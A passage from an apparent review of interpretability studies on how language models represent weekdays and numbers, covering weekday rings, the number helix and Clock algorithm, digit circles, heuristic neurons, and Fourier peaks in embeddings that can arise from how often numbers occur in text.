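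As the researchers moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly. They found the same contrast on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used: the output changed in steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2, and smoothly when they steered the answer position at layer 28. The different prompts therefore don't explain the disagreement.

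This comparison changes the layer and the token position together, but another measurement separates them. With the steering fixed at layer 2, the contrast between days and arcs in the residual stream grew from layer to layer, so the steps develop inside the network and not just in the final conversion to probabilities. This doesn't prove that layer 2 holds only seven states, since later layers could turn a continuous quantity into seven categories. But if they do, position within most of an arc has little effect on what the model does.

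### Seven stable regions

Gupta and colleagues also measured how sensitive the model is at points on and around the ring. They computed the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes with each coordinate at layer 2. They then took its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, to combine all directions into one number. Across 56 angles and 17 radii, they found seven minima, one at each day. The areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like spokes, so the pattern doesn't depend on following one particular curve.

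The next table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the space of the seven averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

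Any model that sorts positions on the ring into seven days will be most sensitive near the boundaries, so the large numbers in the top row mostly follow from the steps. The random directions are more informative because they don't move the activation from one day towards another. In Llama and Mistral, they also had less effect near the days than near the boundaries, which suggests that the regions around the days are stable in general. The difference is only 9% in Llama and 25% in Mistral, and it doesn't appear in GPT-2 XL.

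The seven day names in the vocabulary amplify the pattern but do not fully explain it. They were a possible source because their logits moved a lot, even though their probabilities were tiny. When Gupta and colleagues removed the day names from the output before computing the probabilities, the overall signal became much weaker, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were no more similar to the day names than random tokens were.

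The inference that stable activations are also natural is less secure. Earlier studies, most of them co-written by Heimersheim, found that activations from real text often sit in regions where small changes have little effect. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what causes these plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The sensitivity map is therefore weaker evidence than a direct search for sentences whose activations land on the arcs.

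### Clock times and rainy Mondays

If the arcs encode the time of day, changing the hour should move a day's activation along the ring. The researchers gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 9pm on Monday" for 22 different hours and all seven days. The first principal component mostly separated hours, and the second and third formed the weekday ring. The hour therefore had its own direction, and 99.8% of the variation among the hourly averages lay outside the plane of the ring.

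The small remaining shift was in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But it was never more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle on the ring tracked time evenly, with noon at each day's average, 11pm would be about 24° from that average.

Weather phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" shifted the activations for the days about as far as clock times did, so a shift alone is weak evidence that the model encodes time. The shifts caused by clock times could still be meaningful, because their direction was consistent.

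To test whether the model uses these shifts, Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They moved the activation at "Wednesday" in three ways, by the same distance each time, and calculated the average hour the model predicted:

- Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.
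- Along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with the part that follows the ring removed, it moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction.
- Along a random direction at right angles to the ring, it changed by less than 0.03 hours.

The "late" and "early" direction shows that a change in the time of day can show up with these prompts, and that a push of this size is enough to cause one. The random direction shows that not just any disturbance of the activation causes such a change. These two controls make it hard to dismiss the result along the ring as a failed experiment. If the point halfway to Thursday meant midnight, the predicted hour should have moved by much more than a minute.

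### Doubt between two days

The gradual changes in probability at layer 28 suggest that the arcs could still represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which ranged from full confidence in one day to full confidence in the other. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop of each sentence.

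As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. When the two days were equally likely, it was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than in the fully confident sentences. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again. The researchers averaged the two groups separately because averaging them together could have given a misleading point on the arc. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

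The test is clearest for days that are two or three apart, because the spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the groups to separate cleanly. But the idea that a position between two days represents doubt between them is most plausible for neighbouring days. Halfway round the ring from Monday to Wednesday is Tuesday, which would be a strange way to represent doubt between Monday and Wednesday.

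Wurgaft and colleagues also steered at a different position, where the model is about to name a day, rather than at the full stop of a statement. A model that hesitates between two answers could still produce an intermediate activation there. Their experiment with the larger Llama 3.1 70B gives a hint about this. They asked for sums with up to 20 days and grouped the activations by the number of days added. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed separate circles stacked into a rough cylinder. So there too, overall uncertainty moved the activations in a direction other than around the ring.

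### Searching ordinary text

Testing for time and doubt can't rule out other meanings for the arcs that nobody has thought of. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it, again at layer 28.

The activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers corrected for shifts common to all seven days, by swapping the day names and subtracting the average. Before the correction, the arcs between the days looked full, because activations for the same day were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 ring radii and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. The correction reduced the scatter to 0.23.

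Subtracting an average reduces scatter a little even when there is no shared shift. If the context had moved each day independently, the scatter would have fallen only from 0.65 to about 0.60 (0.65 × √(6/7), a calculation that isn't in the paper). Most of the movement was therefore shared across the days. The subtraction also doesn't remove a rotation, because turning a ring about its centre leaves its average in place. If phrases about the evening had turned the whole ring towards the next day, the clusters would have stayed spread out along the arcs.

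Some activations may still lie over an arc, since the halfway point is only 0.45 from each day. Every excerpt also ended in one of the seven day names, so the search would have missed words such as "weekend", which lies between Saturday and Sunday on Mistral's ring. So a model can place something meaningful between two days, though "weekend" refers to both days rather than a moment between them.

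### Concepts that really are continuous

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring behaves more like seven discrete states than a continuous variable. They accept that the circular arrangement can arise from correlations in the training text, and they don't claim it is spurious. They point out that days are discrete, so weekdays may be the concept most likely to show separate states. They suggest colour as a better test of whether other manifolds are continuous.

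There seems to be no published reply yet. According to the acknowledgements, Engels, Michaud and Thomas Fel (a co-author of the steering study by Wurgaft and colleagues) commented on a draft.

The spline may miss the natural path between the days, and a different curve might have low sensitivity all the way round. Gupta and colleagues chose the spline because Wurgaft and colleagues had used it, and they argue that anyone who interprets fitted manifolds should know if the result depends on the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation curve from data instead, but it still scores the outputs against a spline through averages. The natural-text test avoids most of this problem because it checks for activations in the plane and doesn't depend on the exact path between two days.

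The evidence for continuity is better where the inputs themselves vary smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley and fitted a curve to the network's activations at 100 positions. Steering along the curve produced frames in which the car moved smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous ones. Points on the curve lie close to positions the car had occupied. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives vision-language models sequences of 11 images that change gradually, for example from yellow to red, and finds that the representations change gradually too. That result is observational, but at least the intermediate inputs exist.

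*MAxBench* (2026) proposes a general test that inserts points from a fitted manifold, including points between the averages, and checks whether the outputs are valid examples of the concept. This test can detect curves that produce nonsense, but it wouldn't show whether the space between the days means anything. A ring with seven discrete states would pass, because every point on it could still produce a valid day.

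## The number helix and its baselines

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark claimed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers 0 to 99 on a helix. They compared the helix with several baselines, including one with the numbers in random order, a control that the weekday experiments lack. They also claimed that the models add by manipulating this helix, but the evidence for that claim is much weaker.

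The models had to solve all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-J, because its MLPs have a simpler design.

### Nine functions of a number

After GPT-J's first layer, a Fourier spectrum of the activations for 0 to 360 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark put the two patterns into one formula. They modelled the activation for the number *a* as *C* · *B*(*a*), where

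*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

and *C* is a matrix with one column, a direction in activation space, for each of the nine functions. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. With four circles sharing one line, they call the shape a generalized helix.

For 37, the nine values are 37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68 and 0.73. The third value, sin(π*a*), is zero for every whole number *a*, so only eight of the nine functions vary. The "circle" of period 2 is therefore two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

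Five of the eight working functions, those with periods 2, 5 and 10, depend only on the last digit, so their values are the same for 7, 37 and 87. The other three (the line and the circle of period 100) describe roughly how large the number is.

To find *C*, the researchers reduced the activations to 100 principal components, fitted the nine functions to them by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full space. This reduction loses nothing at the first number's token, where there are only 100 different activations to fit because the second number comes later and can't affect them.

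### Putting the helix into the model

The patching test used pairs of sums that differ in the first number, such as 37 + 25 and 64 + 25. The researchers ran the model on the second sum, replaced the activation at "64" with the fitted point for 37, and measured how much the logit of 62, the answer to the first sum, went up. They averaged this over 100 pairs that the model could solve, and compared the helix with four alternatives:

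- the real activation for 37, which gives a ceiling
- the first nine principal components of that activation
- the four circles without the line
- a polynomial with the terms *a*, *a*², and so on up to *a*⁹.

They then repeated the test on five other tasks in GPT-J. The table gives the score at the best layer for each method.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles only | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
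| *a* + *b* | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the ceiling and PCA 74%. This result is stronger than the gap suggests because PCA retains more of the variance than any other nine-dimensional approximation. The helix's advantage therefore can't come from copying the activation more closely, so the helix must have kept more of what later layers use for addition.

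The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation task. It ties with the polynomial on division and barely beats it on multiplication. The equation task is the most revealing of the three because the answer is *a* itself, so the model only has to repeat it. The helix recovers 68% of the ceiling there, so it seems to leave out part of what identifies a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the activations may contain further structure. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises their result as a helix that is causally implicated in addition and relevant for multiplication and division, which doesn't convey how weak the evidence is for multiplication and division.

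The polynomial patch scores 0.88 on *a* modulo 2, about 90% of the ceiling. This is surprising because even and odd alternate 99 times between 0 and 99, and a polynomial of degree 9 can't fit that pattern. The score rises with the right answer's logit, even if the wrong answer's logit rises just as much, so on this task it probably measures something other than parity. Subtracting the logit of the original answer, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays, would have avoided the problem.

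The circles alone perform almost as well as the helix on every task, and on addition the line adds only 0.38. The patching results are therefore good evidence that the representation has a periodic part, but weak evidence that it also has a line, which would make it a helix rather than a set of circles.

### Checks against overfitting

Kantamneni and Tegmark refitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still beat PCA. They also refitted it after randomly assigning the numbers to positions on the helix, and the resulting patches had no real effect on the answers.

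The scrambled fit was likely to fail because eight functions fitted to 100 numbers in random order would capture only about 8% of the variance (8/99), leaving every patch close to the average activation. The control therefore avoids the weakness of the weekday probe, which could fit even a random order well, but it rules out only the possibility that the formula can fit anything. Any description that keeps similar numbers together would also do better than a scrambled one. The polynomial, for example, scores 3.09 on addition.

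Kantamneni and Tegmark don't report results for either of two stricter baselines. One would encode a number's last digit and rough size without these particular waves. The other would use waves with periods that don't suit decimal numbers, such as 3, 7 and 9.

They also tested whether GPT-J needs the helix by deleting only the helix's dimensions from the activation. This damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation did. They did not compare this with deleting the top nine principal components, which would show whether the damage is specific to the helix.

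### How the periods were chosen

The researchers also fitted helices with one, two or three of the four periods, and for each size they kept the combination with the largest average effect across layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100. Choosing periods by the same score later used to judge the fit can inflate the result, but only for the smaller helices, because the full helix uses all four periods.

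The choice of the four periods is more open to question. Periods 2, 5 and 10 came from the spectrum, and the peak at 2 disappeared when the researchers analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They call this sensitivity a limitation of their Fourier analysis. The peak probably disappeared only because a spectrum of an odd number of values has no entry for a period of exactly 2, so the peak spreads over neighbouring entries. The patches and the neurons that respond to period 2 are better evidence for it.

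The researchers chose period 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people count in tens. The test numbers run from 0 to 99, so a wave of period 100 completes exactly one cycle without repeating. Larger numbers can't show whether it repeats either, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, and the researchers conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. The data therefore can't distinguish a circle of period 100 from any other smooth curve with a similar bend.

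The sine of period 100 also largely duplicates the line. Its correlation with the number itself is −0.78 over the numbers 0 to 99 (a calculation that isn't in the paper), and the researchers found that the directions fitted to the two were similar. The cosine is most of what remains, and it puts 0 and 99 on one side and 50 on the other. Together, the line and the cosine form the arch that Karkada and colleagues derived for ordered sequences such as years. The slow part of the helix could therefore come from word statistics, even though the model uses it for addition.

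Kantamneni and Tegmark tested continuity by fitting a simpler helix, with only the line and the circle of period 100, to all numbers that don't end in 3. They then projected 3, 13 and so on up to 93 into the space of that helix. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence of a true manifold, but any representation that changes gradually from one number to the next would pass. And because 93 is a whole number that the model has seen many times, the test gives no evidence about what lies between 93 and 94.

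### From the helix to the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles. In their account of GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 use these to build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer.

They first replaced the last token's activation with a fitted helix for the sum. At some layers this did better than 27 principal components, and they call it compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. But by the later layers the last token has to contain the answer. If the model represents every number as a helix, the sum will be on a helix too, even if the model looked it up in a table.

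They then examined the individual parts of GPT-J:

- **Attention heads.** Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. The researchers classed 11 as carrying *a* and *b*, five as carrying the sum, and four as mixed. When they restricted each head to its assigned role, they kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs.
- **MLPs.** Eleven of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for the sum described their outputs better and better, and most of their influence passed through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affected the answer more directly.
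- **Neurons.** With 4,587 neurons (about 1%) active and the rest set to their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. The researchers described the input to each of these neurons by a line and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these fits kept roughly 75% of the performance.

This is good evidence about where the sum appears and which periods the neurons respond to. It isn't evidence for the step that defines the Clock, which is multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Such a product contains two waves:

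cos *wa* · cos *wb* = ½ cos *w*(*a*+*b*) + ½ cos *w*(*a*−*b*)

The neuron fits have no term in *a* − *b*, so they can't show how a wave in *a* − *b* arises or what happens to it. Zhong and colleagues also used dependence on *a* − *b* to distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't fit the Pizza formula or any other alternative, and in the small networks a wrong formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the logits.

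They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate the computation, and they suggest that the Clock may be one method among several. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models, which they attribute to Llama's gated MLPs, where each neuron multiplies two quantities. They studied only numbers that are single tokens. A model that splits numbers into digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, would need further steps to combine them.

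"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" argues that a model has reason to prefer circles because adding on a line is inaccurate. The paper fits a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, then adds numbers by their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method is right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J is right over 80% of the time. Even with such a high R², a number's position is typically off by about 1.6, which is enough to make most sums wrong. This explains why circles might help, but a separate code for each digit would prevent the same errors.

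### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, by Levy and Geva, proposes that models represent numbers digit by digit. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, its errors are mostly multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. They then trained circular probes for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third on. The same method in other bases typically stayed below 20%, although base 5 did relatively well. The other bases are a useful null baseline because they change only how the number is written.

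For numbers below 100, digit circles and the helix are nearly the same. The last-digit circle is the helix's period-10 circle. The tens-digit circle puts all the numbers from 30 to 39 at one point, while the helix's period-100 circle spreads them over an arc of about 32°. A calculation that is in neither paper shows that a linear fit from the period-100 circle would explain 97% of the variance in the tens-digit circle. Patching with two-digit numbers can therefore hardly distinguish the two descriptions.

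When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to logits that rise and fall with period 10, but a tens digit that is off by one would produce the same errors, so the errors don't distinguish between these explanations. They found that errors of −10 were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, so forgotten carries are a poor explanation. Carry errors may matter more for longer numbers, since *Close enough?* cites work that traces errors in ten-digit addition to noise pushing a carry signal over a digit boundary.

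The causal evidence for digit circles is weaker than for the helix. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and flipped one digit's circle at layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and so turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit. About half of the answers were "close", for example with the changed digit off by one. A comparable edit along a linear direction succeeded less than 1% of the time, and a random number would be right 0.1% of the time.

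The random baseline for a close answer is higher, at least for the hundreds digit. If "close" means within 100 of the target, a random number from 0 to 999 would be close about 19% of the time, compared with the 47% they report. They also multiplied the edited components by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They conclude that the digit circles matter causally but that the model may also represent the number in other forms.

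### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a different account of two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B. They argue that these models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each stored in individual neurons, rather than by using a general method. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for instance, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those numbers. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the logit of the right answer, and these increases add up.

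In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers plotted when each neuron was active and how much it raised the right answer, and could match 91% of the neurons to at least one type of rule. They then ran two removal tests:

1. They deleted all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that didn't. The average fall was 29 points, from 95%.
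2. For each prompt, they deleted neurons whose rules applied to it. This did far more damage than deleting the same number of neurons with rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The second test has a well-matched control, since both sets of neurons matter for arithmetic, but it is less specific than it seems. The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule partly by how much it raised the right answer on the prompts tested, so deleting it should hurt those prompts whether or not the rule describes the neuron well. A neuron that carried one period of the Clock would also pass, because it would be active for a regularly spaced set of sums and the researchers would assign it to a rule about remainders.

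The two papers therefore disagree more about how to interpret the neurons than about what they respond to. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to a range of results follows a slowly changing feature, such as the line or the wave of period 100. Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" because many other rules are involved, and they acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise. Their prediction about errors also failed in part. They expected Llama to fail on prompts to which too few rules applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although these neurons promoted the right answer slightly less.

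One could decide between the accounts by removing all neurons of a single period and looking at the errors. If the model adds on circles, losing period 5 should make it confuse particular answers. If the neurons are instead a few unrelated rules, losing them should only make the model less accurate on the prompts they cover. Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the two neurons of period 2 in Llama, and the result favoured circles. However, the test involved only one layer, and the wider bag of rules extends over 16.

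### An ordered curve that GPT-2 hardly needed

An earlier study shows why ablating the helix matters. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid endings a probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

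PCA of the activations at the last token placed the starting years in order along a clockwise curve. The outputs of an attention head that carries the year to this position had the same order, while those of an irrelevant head did not. The model's token embeddings already had this order, except for the years 02 to 09, which formed a separate group.

The ordered structure of the years was a plausible input for comparing them, but when Hanna and colleagues deleted the dimensions found with PCA, the model did almost as well as before. They also erased the year from the attention heads' output with LEACE, a method that removes all information a linear probe could read. The model's score fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. They conclude that the ordered structure may not fully explain the model's ability to compare years.

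This doesn't contradict the results for the helix, since GPT-2 is a smaller model and was tested on a different task, and the plotted curve had two dimensions instead of nine. But the plots alone are not enough to predict which of the two shapes the model depends on.

### Other models and longer numbers

Feucht and colleagues came closest to replicating the helix, working on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes for every whole period from 1 to 150 instead of choosing a few in advance, and reliably recovered all four periods of the helix, along with 20 and 50. The helix's list of periods therefore seems correct but incomplete. Their patching and steering experiments add causal evidence in the model where Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that the helix for the sum was weakest. Feucht and colleagues don't compare the helix formula with PCA or a polynomial, so they haven't repeated the main test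 of the helix.

Periodic number codes are common but apparently not universal. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that a probe built on sine waves can read numbers from the token embeddings of several models almost perfectly, but that OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern. It also reports that embeddings that fit the pattern less precisely account for some of the models' arithmetic errors, and that moving them closer to it improved accuracy. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) claims that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit, which supports the digit-based side.

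A good representation of numbers also doesn't guarantee a general method for adding. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used linear probes at the answer position to look for the remainders of the two numbers and of their sum. Training improved the representation of these remainders, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. Testing on longer numbers changes both the addition and the numbers to be represented, so the failure could lie in either.

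## Periodic peaks in number embeddings that carry no modular structure

Kantamneni and Tegmark took three of the helix's periods, 2, 5 and 10, from peaks in a Fourier spectrum. Zhou, Fu and colleagues had reported peaks at the same periods eight months earlier in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), and argued that models use them to add. In 2026, Zhou, Fu and their two colleagues, now with Mikhail Belkin, showed that the peaks also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved.

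### Filtering waves out of GPT-2

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260, until it answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They then computed the Fourier spectrum of what each attention and MLP layer adds to the logits of the numbers 0 to 520. In the last 15 layers, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also produced strong long waves. The researchers proposed that the long waves give the rough size of the answer and the short ones determine its remainders, such as whether it is even.

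To test this, they filtered the layers' outputs, replacing each one with the closest vector that adds nothing to the number logits at the frequencies being removed. They counted periods of about 10 or less as short. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Layers filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

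The errors are more informative than the accuracies. The filter for short waves removes about four fifths of all frequencies, not just the four peaks, and the researchers report no comparison with an equally large random removal. Without short waves, the model missed by less than 6, but we would expect near misses from any model whose logits have lost their fine detail. Without long waves in the MLPs, it missed by 10, 50 or 100 and still got the last digit right. These errors are more specific, because the remaining waves must have lined up with the answer. When the researchers kept only the wave of period 2 in another test, the model's prediction was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time.

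This alignment is better evidence than the peaks in the logits, which GPT-2 could produce without doing any arithmetic. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score them, and a number's logit is the dot product of the activation with that number's vector. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that if the activation points in a random direction, the expected power of the logits at each frequency is proportional to the table's power at that frequency. So if the table has a peak at period 10, the logits will tend to have one too, but a random activation would not align the wave's crests with the right answer.

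GPT-2's number embeddings have peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues argued that GPT-2 acquires these peaks in pre-training and needs them to add precisely. GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, from random weights, had no such peaks and reached only 94.44% accuracy, with every prediction within 2 of the answer. GPT-2-small, a much smaller model, reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs that started with the pre-trained embeddings and kept them fixed.

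Pre-trained embeddings clearly help, but they contain other information besides periodic waves, such as the rough size of each number. To show that the waves cause the improvement, the researchers would have had to test embeddings with the peaks removed, or with little besides the peaks.

### The same peaks without a model

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. The spectrum of the number tokens' raw frequencies had the same peaks.

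The frequencies of numbers in text are periodic because people like round numbers. *Large scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, a study of more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, found that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. In a billion words of web text, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found twelve numbers that were at least twice as common as both the number before and the number after: 20, 30, 40, 45, 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 100. All are multiples of 5, and nine are multiples of 10. A bump at every tenth number is enough to produce equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 (a standard property of Fourier spectra), and extra bumps at numbers such as 45 and 75 strengthen the peaks at 5 and 2.5.

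A model's vectors can easily encode token frequency. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) plotted activations from four layers of RoBERTa and found rare tokens in a different region from common ones. If even one direction in a number embedding tracks how common the number is, the whole embedding table will have periodic peaks.

The two usual baselines, an untrained network and shuffled numbers, can't show whether the peaks come only from how often each number appears in text. Neither baseline has peaks, so the real embeddings would pass both tests even if they encoded nothing but these frequencies. The embeddings should be compared with the frequencies themselves.

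Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* that different model families develop equivalent wave-like structures for numbers. Shared peaks alone would be unsurprising, since the models learn from similar text. They also report that number representations are broadly interchangeable between models, which is harder to explain by how often numbers appear in that text.

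### Reading the last digit

For a period to be useful in arithmetic, a model has to be able to tell which numbers share a remainder. With a period of 10, this means telling the last digit. Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read *n* mod *T* (the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*) from the embedding of *n*. They scored each probe by its agreement above chance:

(accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

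This is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

Several networks of roughly 300 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. At *T* = 10, the transformer scored 85.4% (about 87% in plain accuracy), and Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a form of attention, scored 77.8% (about 80%). An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was near chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's whole spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies.

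Part of the gap comes from the training method, because the two high-scoring models used an optimiser called Muon while the LSTM used AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72.1% and Gated DeltaNet 69.7%, still far above the LSTM. Adding residual connections, so that each LSTM layer added its output to a running total, raised the LSTM's score at *T* = 10 to 39%.

### Why a large peak can be useless

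The paper's theorem explains how embeddings can have a peak at period *T* even when a probe can't recover a number's remainder modulo *T*. Let Φ be the total power of the embeddings of 0 to *N* − 1 at period *T* and its harmonics (*T*/2, *T*/3 and so on). If the embeddings are grouped by remainder and averaged within each group, Φ/*N* is exactly the mean squared distance of the group averages from the overall average. A probe's accuracy depends both on how far apart these group averages are and on how widely the embeddings in each group scatter around their average, but a peak measures only the distance between the averages.

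The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can read *n* mod *T* better than chance.
2. However large Φ is, there are embeddings for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

The following example of the second part is a calculation with simpler values than the paper uses. Take the numbers 0 to 999 and write each as *n* = *r* + 10*m*, so that *r* is the last digit. Put *n* on a line at the position

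*e*(*n*) = *r* + 5*m*

The number 37 then sits at 7 + 15 = 22, and so does 42, at 2 + 20.

Because *m* = (*n* − *r*)/10, the position also equals *n*/2 + *r*/2. The term *n*/2 rises steadily, and its power falls off smoothly from long periods to short ones. The term *r*/2 repeats every ten numbers, so all its power is at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. At period 10 the two terms have the same amplitude and phase, so adding them doubles the amplitude. This gives the spectrum a clear peak, with about four times the power of the frequencies on either side.

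A linear classifier gives each digit a score that is a linear function of *e* and predicts the digit with the highest score. Each digit's score can be highest on only one stretch of positions, so the classifier divides the positions into at most ten stretches and predicts one digit on each. Numbers ending in 3 sit at positions 3, 8, 13 and so on up to 498, and numbers ending in any other digit are also spaced 5 apart. A stretch of *L* consecutive positions therefore contains at most (*L* + 4)/5 numbers with the predicted digit. There are 505 positions, from 0 to 504, so the classifier can get at most (505 + 40)/5 = 109 of the 1,000 numbers right, compared with 100 for predicting the same digit everywhere.

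The last digit accounts for only 0.04% of the variance in *e*. The peak at period 10 is still visible in the spectrum because nearby periods have little power. The scatter that makes the classifier fail comes almost entirely from the steady rise, whose power is concentrated at low frequencies.

The example works only because the digit and the rest of the number share one dimension. If the two parts lay on independent axes, as Fu and colleagues describe them in their web summary, a classifier could get every number right by reading only the digit's axis. Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the two parts can overlap to varying degrees. In the LSTM, the scatter within groups was extremely uneven across directions, and the residual connections made it much less uneven.

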